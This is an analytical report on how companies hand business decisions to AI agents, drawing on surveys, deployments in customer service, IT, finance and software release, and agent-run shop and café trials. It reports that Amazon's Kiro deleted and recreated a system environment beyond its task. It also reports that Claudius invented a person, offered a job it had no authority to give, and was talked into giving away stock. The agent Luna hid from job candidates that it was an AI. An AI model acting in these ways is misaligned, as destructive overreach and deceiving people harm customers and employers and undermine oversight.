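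Sixteen of the 20 agents covered in the interviews followed a sequence of tasks that engineers had set in advance. Only one could explore freely, and its developers confined it to a test environment. In the survey, over nine in ten systems served people rather than other software, and about half served the company's own employees, who are well placed to notice a bad answer. But 72% of respondents said they had built their agents partly to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. A company could therefore keep a person at every tenth step and still considerably reduce human involvement, measured in working time.

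Pan and colleagues recruited survey participants through professional networks, an online course and events for people who build agents. They ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The results are more useful for explaining why teams limited their agents in 2025 than for estimating what share of companies do so now.

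### Why company surveys disagree

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents with core processes. In financial services, by contrast, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive.

Other results fall in between. Zapier, which sells automation software, published *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes research by the consultancy EY with Oxford Economics, and its *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) covers a similar project by IBM. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports on a survey run by the technology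 news site VentureBeat. DSIT, the British government's department for science and technology, asked about human checking in its *AI Adoption Research* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, in CIO Dive | Financial firms with agents | Firms that give agents autonomy | 93% |
| VentureBeat, in Plumb | Organizations with autonomous agents | Allow some changes to live systems without human review, or are preparing to within a year | 56% |
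| IBM, in EconoTimes | 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI | Say that agents act across workflows | 48% |
| Zapier | Executives | Limit human oversight to high-stakes work, or have none | 45% |
| EY, in EconoTimes | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Let agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| DSIT | 700 British businesses that use AI | Apply no human input or checking to AI outputs | 2% |

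These results are compatible because a company can let an agent act without fully trusting it, just as it can let a new buyer spend up to a limit. So 6% of companies could trust agents completely while 41% let them make some important decisions.

Several survey questions group different arrangements together. Zapier's 45% would include both the hypothetical factory that lets its agent buy bearings for up to $1,000 and a company that checks nothing. Zapier puts the share that gives AI full autonomy at 15%. VentureBeat combines companies that already allow unreviewed changes with others that only plan to. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. What their AI can do may be quite different from what their companies allow it to do on an ordinary day.

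Most of these surveys also count companies rather than decisions. An older official survey of British finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted individual uses of AI as well. It found that 75% of firms reported using AI. According to The Stack, a technology news site, only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. If every firm had 50 uses for AI and one ran autonomously, only 2% of uses would be autonomous, but 100% of firms could report having autonomous AI.

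The choice of respondents also affects the results. Executives responsible for AI may know the company's policy without knowing how staff apply it, and they have reason to present their programmes as advanced. Technical staff describe tighter limits. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes research by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, in which 1,100 developers and other technology professionals reported a sharp rise in the use of agents, but most organizations still restricted the agents' autonomy. That agrees with Pan and colleagues' findings. However, the surveys used different questions, so executives and engineers might not disagree about the same company.

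Survey sponsors influence which questions people answer. EY advises companies on AI controls, and its survey links connected controls with larger savings. Only 6% of its respondents had what EY calls a full "chain of control", meaning that they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY also reports that 99% of organizations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remedial work. With a share that high, the category probably includes minor faults as well as serious failures, but the result suggests that people are still stepping in.

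### What official surveys leave out

Governments have less commercial interest in the results of their surveys, which usually cover a broader range of companies but ask mostly about AI in general rather than agents. DSIT's contractors interviewed 3,500 British businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. They found that 16% used AI and that only 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. Among businesses using AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% reported some and 10% reported a little.

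Those answers are mostly about people checking text, since 85% of the businesses using AI used it to process or generate language. In follow-up interviews, one firm described an employee proofreading a blog post that ChatGPT had written. Very few businesses could explain what an agent was, and only 59 reported using one. DSIT did not ask separately how businesses supervise agents, and 59 would have been too few to support firm conclusions anyway.

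More recent statistics have the same gap. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive. The ONS list of technologies includes language models and machine learning but has no category for agents.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. The response rate was around 10%, so the businesses that answered may differ from those that did not.

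These findings make it unlikely that AI had replaced people across much of American business by early 2026. They do not show whether people still approved the decisions or how closely they checked them. For example, the agent that drafts the factory's orders would count as helping the manager, whether or not the manager checked them.

Official figures also vary with the method. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the new wording, 18% of firms used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, but the share was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. For example, if one company with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the companies use AI, but that company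 employs 92% of the workers.

### Which way human involvement is moving

The best evidence of a decline in human involvement comes from Claude Code. Its experienced users approve fewer individual actions, and Anthropic's staff intervened less often over several months of 2025. It is much less clear whether people in purchasing, finance or customer service have also become less involved, because those activities make up a small part of Anthropic's data and mistakes in them can be harder to spot.

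Repeated company surveys show opposite trends. JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems, found that the share of organizations requiring human review of high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. In VentureBeat's survey, the share allowing or preparing for unreviewed changes to live systems fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Plumb interprets the drop as growing hesitancy. Some companies may have reconsidered their plans, but it would be surprising if nearly a fifth had done so within a month. A different mix of respondents could explain much of the change.

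A better comparison for finance may soon be available. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority are updating their 2024 survey. If they again ask what share of AI uses is fully autonomous, the update would show whether that share has risen from 2%. It would still count a system that approves millions of small payments the same as one that makes a few decisions a year.

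To settle the question, researchers would need records of completed decisions from the same companies before and after they introduced agents. They could draw random samples of specific kinds of decision, such as refunds or purchase orders. For each case, they would record the amount, who or what proposed it, whether a person approved it before it took effect, and how long that person spent. They would also have to look for later checks, such as a clerk matching an invoice to a delivery. A model provider cannot do this alone because it has data only on its own traffic.

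Within one company, a sample of about 350 refunds from each period would usually be enough to detect a fall in human approval from 70% to 60%. A study of a whole industry would need many companies, because refunds from the same firm tend to follow the same rules. Official surveys could start with a simpler question, asking each company how many of the last 100 refunds it paid were first approved by a person.

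## Which business decisions agents take, function by function

Companies rarely hand an agent a whole decision. A company may let an agent propose refunds without paying them, or pay them up to a limit. Published accounts often leave unclear how much the agent decided, because companies report how many requests it "resolved" or "handled", which can mean anything from looking up a parcel to cancelling a contract. Agents act most freely in customer service and routine order handling. In strategy and large investments, they mainly prepare material for executives. Lenders, insurers and retailers had automated many decisions before language-model agents existed, so agents may change less in those businesses than they seem to.

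### Customer service and order handling

Airbnb's AI assistant resolved roughly a third of customer issues without a human agent in the last quarter of 2025 and over 40% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CXM's *Airbnb Claims “Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel”*. In August 2026 the chief executive, Brian Chesky, told investors the figure was 45% (Fortune, 2026). The share is rising, but it counts a question about check-in times the same as a demand for a refund.

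*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an agent, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The agent could take only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. Each of its chats had a designated worker who could take over at any time, and a monitoring program passed the chat to that worker if the problem was beyond the agent or the customer was becoming frustrated.

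The agent finished 35% of its chats without a person stepping in. At that rate, it would have completed about 2% of all chats alone if it had received every suitable one. It also had little discretion, because it followed the same standard procedures as the human workers. These were decision trees that prescribed a response to each common problem, so Alibaba had in effect approved the answers in advance.

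Chats that the agent finished alone were 65% shorter than similar chats handled by people. Customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem within a week, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. When a person took over because of a technical problem, the chat lasted 19% longer than a fully human one, but ratings and repeat contacts did not differ significantly.

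Handovers went badly when the program had detected frustration. Those chats lasted 41% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points, and the share of customers who made contact again rose by six percentage points. Workers also wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they usually did so earlier, and ratings fell less, by 0.52 points.

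These comparisons between types of handover are weaker evidence than the trial as a whole because some customers may have been harder to please from the start, even though the researchers matched each chat to a similar one in the control group. In the trial's randomized comparison, customers gave slightly higher ratings to the chats that supervising workers handled themselves.

The trial used a 2024 system, and newer ones can probably finish more chats. But 43% of all the chats in the trial led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, so a company that counts every closed chat as a resolution will overstate how many issues it resolves.

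Standard customer service products now include refund processing. Amazon Web Services added new capabilities to its customer service agents in late November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Companies that use such an agent still have to choose their refund policy and any spending limit. "Processing" a refund may mean paying one that a policy or an employee has already approved.

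At L'Oréal, software saves advisers time by issuing discount codes, but the advisers still decide who gets one. To give a customer a code, an adviser once clicked through about 15 screens over ten minutes. Now the adviser types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customers will then have some say over when a person steps in, so the agent will no longer make that decision alone.

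Order entry is closer to full automation. The consumer goods company Unilever receives about 20 million orders a year, including about 2 million sent as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets or photos of paper forms. Five agents now read, check and enter such orders in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes. PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026) reports that 95% of orders in the 11 pilot markets go through without human handling. But the agents mostly carry out a decision the customer has already made about what to buy. Older software can presumably read the other 18 million orders, which would limit the agents' effect to about a tenth of the total.

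### IT support

Fixify, which sells software that automates IT help desks, has published one of the few studies based on logs of agents at work. It covers 13 weeks between March and June 2026, when agents at more than 40 client companies wrote 17,929 plans containing 147,351 steps. According to Techstrong IT, agents carried out about a third of the actions in these workflows, but human analysts decided whether each proposed action would run.

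Agents did the largest share of the work on software requests, security tasks and collaboration tools. The security tasks included resetting passwords and unlocking accounts, according to *AI agents now handle one-third of IT actions*, an account of the study by the consultancy Okoone. People were more involved in hardware, access rights, and opening or closing accounts when employees joined or left.

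According to Okoone, 39.4% of the agents' actions ran a specific skill, meaning that the agent performed a particular task. Most of the rest were comments, waiting, instructions to analysts, and messages to the employee who had asked for help. Only 1.1%, or about 1,600 actions, ran an entire workflow. Even if each of these belonged to a different plan, more than nine in ten plans included none. Taking a third of the actions therefore does not mean making anywhere near a third of the decisions.

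During the study, the agents' share of executed actions rose from 23% in March to 41% in June, while analysts' rejections fell from 27% of proposals to 16%. Okoone describes the rise to 41% as a rise in approvals, which is hard to reconcile with the rejection rates unless about half of the proposals in March were neither approved nor rejected. Fixify concludes that the agents became better at proposing what analysts would accept. The median length of the agents' plans also fell from 18 steps to 13, which may have made them easier to approve. Analysts could also have become less careful.

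Approved actions could still fail. Across the study, 9.6% of skill executions failed, and the rate rose to 18.5% in work on employees joining or leaving. In nearly half of the failures, the agent could not find the account or other item it expected, often because company records were out of date. An analyst reading the plan might have relied on the same records. Some of these failures were harmless because somebody had already made the change.

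In Fixify's earlier analysis of more than 50,000 support tickets, teams took an average of 4.4 hours to resolve tickets that were at least 75% automated, compared with roughly three days for teams without automation, according to the trade news site Channel Dive. Automation probably accounts for only part of this difference, since a password reset is both easier to automate and quicker to finish than a laptop repair.

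### Finance and accounts payable

In a survey for the technology company Maximor, 79% of 100 chief financial officers said that agents handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload. All 100 worked at companies with annual revenue between $50 million and $500 million. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* also reports that 86% of respondents had encountered inaccurate or invented data when using AI for finance, and that two-thirds considered human oversight extremely or very critical to accuracy.

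A quarter of the workload could include very few decisions. Accounts-payable software has long been able to compare an invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, and release the payment if all three match. Agents become useful when they don't match. Suppose the hypothetical factory ordered bearings for $5,000 and receives a bill for $5,150. A fixed rule might stop the payment and leave a clerk to investigate. An agent could search the emails, find that the supplier had warned of a $150 delivery charge, and recommend paying. If the clerk approves without opening the emails, the agent has real authority over a question the old software left to people.

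Collecting money is a safer first task for agents than paying it out, since a company can apologize for a mistaken reminder. The food company Nestlé is introducing agents made by the software company SAP for collections, according to PYMNTS. The same article reports that the average company now automates 73% of its work on customer payments, but that figure covers all automation, so fixed rules may account for much of it.

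### Procurement and supplier negotiation

Walmart was using a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with smaller suppliers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Walmart's buyers set the range of acceptable terms, and the chatbot negotiated terms such as discounts and payment dates within that range. In a pilot that began in 2021, the chatbot reached agreement with about two-thirds of the suppliers involved.

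Many of those contracts had been too small to be worth a buyer's time, and the suppliers had accepted standard terms. The chatbot therefore took on negotiations that might otherwise never have happened, and people lost little of their earlier role. A language-model agent can respond to arguments nobody anticipated, but this also makes it harder for a buyer to predict what it might concede.

Some companies do not let their agents make purchases. Capital One's agents help car buyers compare vehicles and book appointments with sales representatives, but they do not buy the car, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution*.

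### Lending and insurance claims

Many lenders handed loan decisions to statistical models long ago, even though each loan can involve thousands of dollars and a borrower may take years to default. The American online lender Upstart reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 needed no human involvement from the company, though the banks that fund such loans still set their own credit policies. In insurance, Lemonade told investors in 2020 that its software handled about a third of claims from start to finish.

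These figures are a baseline for judging newer agents. If a bank already approves 90% of a type of loan by formula, an agent can reduce human approval only in the remaining 10%. Those are likely to be the harder cases, such as an applicant whose stated income does not match their bank statements. An agent might collect the missing documents and summarize them for a credit officer, or it might be allowed to decide the case itself.

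*Agentic AI is clearing the desk of routine work* (Ferncombe, 2026) reports that in one trial of such preparation, QuantumBlack Labs, part of the consultancy McKinsey, raised the productivity of credit analysts by up to 60%. The analysts may still decide every loan, but they may also spend less time on each one and rely more on the agent's summary.

### Pricing and inventory

Airlines have used software to adjust fares since the 1980s, and many shops reorder stock automatically when it runs low. Staff choose the forecasting method and set limits such as a minimum price. They usually look at individual decisions only when something unusual happens.

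A language-model agent can use information that the older system could not. It might read an email about a late shipment and raise the next order from another supplier. The forecasting model would still estimate demand, but the agent would decide when to depart from the model's recommendation. Any further loss of human involvement would therefore come mainly from these exceptions.

### Hiring

Employers used software to filter job applications before they had agents. If a program ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the recruiter formally makes the hire, but the program has in effect rejected 480 people. Language-model agents can read CVs in more detail than keyword filters, and some can interview applicants, so they have more influence over who reaches the recruiter, even if a manager still makes every offer. Some applicants have challenged automated screening in court.

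Much other work in human resources, such as explaining the holiday policy, involves no decision about whom to hire, and an agent can reduce this work for HR staff. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM's HR agent answers 94% of the queries it receives, while the company is tripling its graduate hiring.

### Releasing software

Agents write much of the code at some companies, but deploying it is a separate decision. In 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval before deploying AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

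An agent can turn a limited task into a large decision. In December 2025, engineers allowed Amazon's Kiro coding tool to make certain changes to a system. Kiro chose to make them by deleting the system's environment and recreating it, which interrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*.

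The later outages included a six-hour failure that stopped millions of customers from checking out, but AI's part in them is disputed. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. Several engineers also told the Financial Times that job cuts had led to more urgent incidents in their units. The new rule is still a clear case of a company restoring human approval for a type of action. It may work badly if the senior engineers now have more code to check and fewer colleagues to help.

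### Strategy, capital allocation and the board

In *Decision Agents Bring AI into the Boardroom*, Schmidt, Heuser and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that carry out tasks from "decision agents", which compare options and recommend one. The team works for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells a decision agent. BCG's agent can prepare a memo for an executive committee on how to divide investment or whether to enter a new market. During the meeting, the executives can change an assumption, such as next year's sales, and see how the recommendation changes.

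In BCG's account, executives still make the choice and are accountable for it. Its article gives no example of an agent committing a company's capital on its own. It also describes little investment in this use so far, with fewer than a fifth of leaders in BCG's survey of some 2,400 executives ranking decision-making among their top priorities for AI spending. Other agents produce material that executives or clients may read before deciding. One at JPMorgan Chase can draft an investment banking presentation in 30 seconds, according to PYMNTS.

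An agent that only prepares the options can still settle a decision that executives formally make. BCG suggests using an agent to calculate the point at which a risk is worth paying to reduce, and to offer ways of reducing risks above it. Suppose a supplier's failure would cost $2 million, and a backup supplier would cost $150,000 a year. If the agent puts the chance of failure at 10% a year, the expected loss is $200,000 and the backup looks worthwhile. If it puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the executives may never see the option.

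Executives have some protection against this because they can change assumptions during a meeting. They could ask what happens at 8% and find that the backup is worth buying. But they can do so only if the risk is on the agenda and someone has a reason to doubt the original estimate.

Companies already let trading programs commit capital in small amounts. Decisions to build factories are different because a company makes too few of them to test whether its method works, and each depends on particular circumstances.

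### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish instalment credit provider, is the best-known example of a company that retreated from AI. In early 2024 it said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna began recruiting human staff again in 2025, according to an Associated Press article on companies that rehire after replacing staff with AI (Bussewitz, 2026). Its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far in relying on AI to cut costs.

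But Klarna's agent kept most of the work. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025). Klarna mainly restored a way for customers to reach a person. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an account from the Tuck School of Business, one of the Alibaba researchers' universities, says that Klarna's AI had trouble with complex problems and subtle human interactions, much as Taobao's did.

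Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew plans to cut 45 jobs after its AI customer service launched and calls to human staff rose instead of falling, according to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The bank had misjudged how much work would remain, but that does not mean the AI made bad decisions in the calls it handled.

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Illingworth quotes a Ford vice president as saying the company had wrongly believed that AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a good vehicle. Ford still credits AI with part of its recent improvement in quality. The tools were automated systems and may have had little in common with the agents that answer emails or write code.

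Surveys suggest that companies often regret or reverse AI-related job cuts. The career-transition company Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs, and Huxiu reports that 54.6% of the companies found their AI-related cuts not worthwhile because the technology needed more human supervision than expected. The recruitment company Robert Half found that 32% of companies that had cut posts because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Both firms do business with employers that are changing their workforce, and Bussewitz notes it is hard to know how often reversals happen. Restored posts are also weak evidence that people are making the decisions again, because the new employees may mainly supervise the agent.

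### Does low risk explain what companies delegate?

Many of these cases suggest that companies hand a decision to an agent when mistakes do little harm, someone can undo them, the decision recurs often, and the result is soon visible. Order entry and most password resets meet all four conditions, while the decision to enter a new market meets none. Fixify's clients also kept people more involved in access rights than in ordinary software requests, perhaps because they worried about the consequences.

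Small refunds are a partial exception. Recovering a mistaken $30 refund usually costs at least $30, so the payment is in practice irreversible. Companies can tolerate that because the sum is small. But an agent applies the same rule to many requests, so the choice of rule matters much more than any one payment. If an agent handles 500,000 requests for $30 refunds and wrongly pays 2% of them, the company loses $300,000, which is the risk the manager took by approving the agent's rule.

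Lending is a clearer exception because the sums are larger, a lender cannot easily undo a bad loan, and the result may take years to appear. Lenders could automate the decision because they had records of past loans to test their models on and could charge enough interest to cover expected defaults. This suggests that being able to estimate the average error rate before delegating matters more than getting quick feedback on each decision. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found that engineers restrict agents when they cannot readily check the results.

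L'Oréal's discount codes are an exception. A human adviser still decides who gets one, though the codes are probably cheap and frequent enough to delegate that decision to an agent. The adviser is already talking to the customer, so automating the decision might save only a few seconds.

When a company decides how much to delegate to an agent, the worst plausible mistake is a better measure of risk than the usual one, especially if the agent can choose its own way of doing the task, as Kiro did in Amazon's case. Engineers can reverse many software changes within minutes and often learn quickly whether a change has worked, but one bad change can shut down an online shop that serves millions of people. A company that judged the risk by an ordinary change would delegate too much.

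Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that repetitive work produces many examples and clear instructions, which make it easier to automate whether or not managers have thought about risk. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing decisions that are equally easy for the agent but differ in their consequences. For example, if a company applied the same rules to refunds of $20 and $2,000 but required human approval only for the larger ones, the agent's ability could not explain the difference.

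The table covers the deployments and products above, including older software where it had already taken over part of the decision.

| Function | Stages delegated | Remaining human role |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Proposing and carrying out standard responses | Set procedures, supervise chats and take over difficult ones |
| Order entry | Carrying out customers' orders | Handle the orders that agents cannot process |
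| IT support | Proposing steps and carrying out approved ones | Approve or reject each proposed action; do much of the hardware and access work |
| Finance | Parts of proposing and carrying out; older software also approves matching invoices | Check accuracy and settle disputed items |
| Supplier negotiation | Proposing and agreeing terms within a set range | Set the range and negotiate larger contracts |
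| Lending and claims | Older models approve many routine cases; newer tools help analysts prepare | Set policy and decide exceptions |
| Pricing and inventory | Older software proposes, approves and carries out routine changes | Set limits and deal with unusual events |
| Hiring | Ranking and filtering applicants | Choose among those who remain and make offers |
| Software release | Proposing code and carrying out some changes | Approve changes, with senior approval for some AI-assisted work at Amazon |
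| Strategy and capital | Proposing options and testing assumptions | Choose, commit the money and monitor the result |

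## Trials in which agents ran a whole business

Established firms mostly give agents only part of a decision. Andon Labs, a start-up with staff in San Francisco and Stockholm, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café, and let them make nearly every operating decision.

Andon has a commercial interest in autonomous businesses. It promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, its profile on that investor's site. Its main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models work unsupervised, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. In September 2026 it began offering outsiders the platform it uses to run these businesses.

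### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Andon and Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon's staff stocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

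Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but its commercial judgement was poor. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, a novelty popular with the staff, for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could take one for free. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

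Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item bought for $3 and priced at $4 earns nothing. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days, and the shop lost money.

Claudius also made errors unrelated to pricing. On 31 March, it described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist, and the next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know why this behavior started or stopped. Employees noticed at once because they were chatting with the agent all day, but a manager who saw only the weekly accounts would probably have missed it.

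### A second agent as chief executive

In the next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a stock system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

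Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After Anthropic added Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about 89% of the requests for leniency. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits.

The extra refunds could easily have cost more than the cut in discounts saved. For example, a shop selling $4 items would save $80 by cutting its $1 discounts from 100 to 20, but would lose $160 if full refunds rose from 20 to 60 over the same period. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

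The shop had one agent propose decisions and another ratify them, as Fama and Jensen recommend, but Cash, the ratifier, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and was prone to many of the same mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The two agents also sometimes talked through the night, trading messages about "eternal transcendence".

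Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. Its new prompts had Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. The quoted prices were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. The new tools helped with this, and so did a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise and made a decent profit on many items. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

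Anthropic could not measure how much each change contributed, because it kept adjusting the set-up and had no second shop for comparison. Better prompts also reduced the discounts, and employees were getting tired of asking for them, so Cash was not responsible for the whole 80% drop.

People still had a good deal of control. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of payment so that it would always check with a person before buying. Staff also stepped in when its decisions went wrong. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Another employee persuaded it to announce that a member of staff had won an election for chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reinstate Cash.

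Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system. Within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that the reporters had talked it into buying for marketing. The reporters also staged a boardroom coup against Cash, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon's next business, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon took a three-year lease on premises and told Luna to run a profitable shop there, giving it a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and telephone. The shop, Andon Market,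 opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and prints.

Luna found painters for the shop on the review site Yelp, according to Andon's launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. A summary of the same post, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, reports that Luna did not tell some job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job.

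Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, states that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", a role filled by Andon's staff. A language model's description of its own work is weak evidence. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions.

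A clerk quoted on the same page told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room, because going there would have left the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. Luna was his boss, but the clerk, who could see the shop, had some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

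Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan reports that people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines in August 2026 described this as Luna firing the worker. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff asked it to find the policy in its records and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

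By September, Luna's budget had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and sales were well below the cost of running the model. The agent's decisions don't account for all of this loss. Andon's founders signed the lease, and if the budget has to cover the rent of $7,500 a month, rent alone would come to $37,500 over five months.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since 18 April 2026. It chose the coffee beans, set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits, according to Business Today (2026). It also arranged electricity and internet access and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026). Baristas make the coffee and take instructions from Mona over Slack.

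The agent had more trouble with supplies than with paperwork. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

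Hanna Petersson of Andon blames the ordering mistakes on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent loses its record of it. That could explain the excess gloves, and a stock system like the one Claudius received might prevent such over-ordering. The limited window explains the canned tomatoes less convincingly, because they do not belong in a fresh sandwich regardless of stock.

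By 12 May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on one-off opening costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported in November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases and that on many days the model's fees matched or exceeded sales. Nine purchases at $10 each would bring in $90, compared with average sales of more than $230 a day in the opening weeks.

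### Simulated businesses and a three-day trial

Both the shop and the café began with models that AI companies have since improved on. Simulations make models easier to compare because each one can face the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine. Each task, such as placing an order or setting a price, is simple, but it is hard to stay consistent over a run of more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

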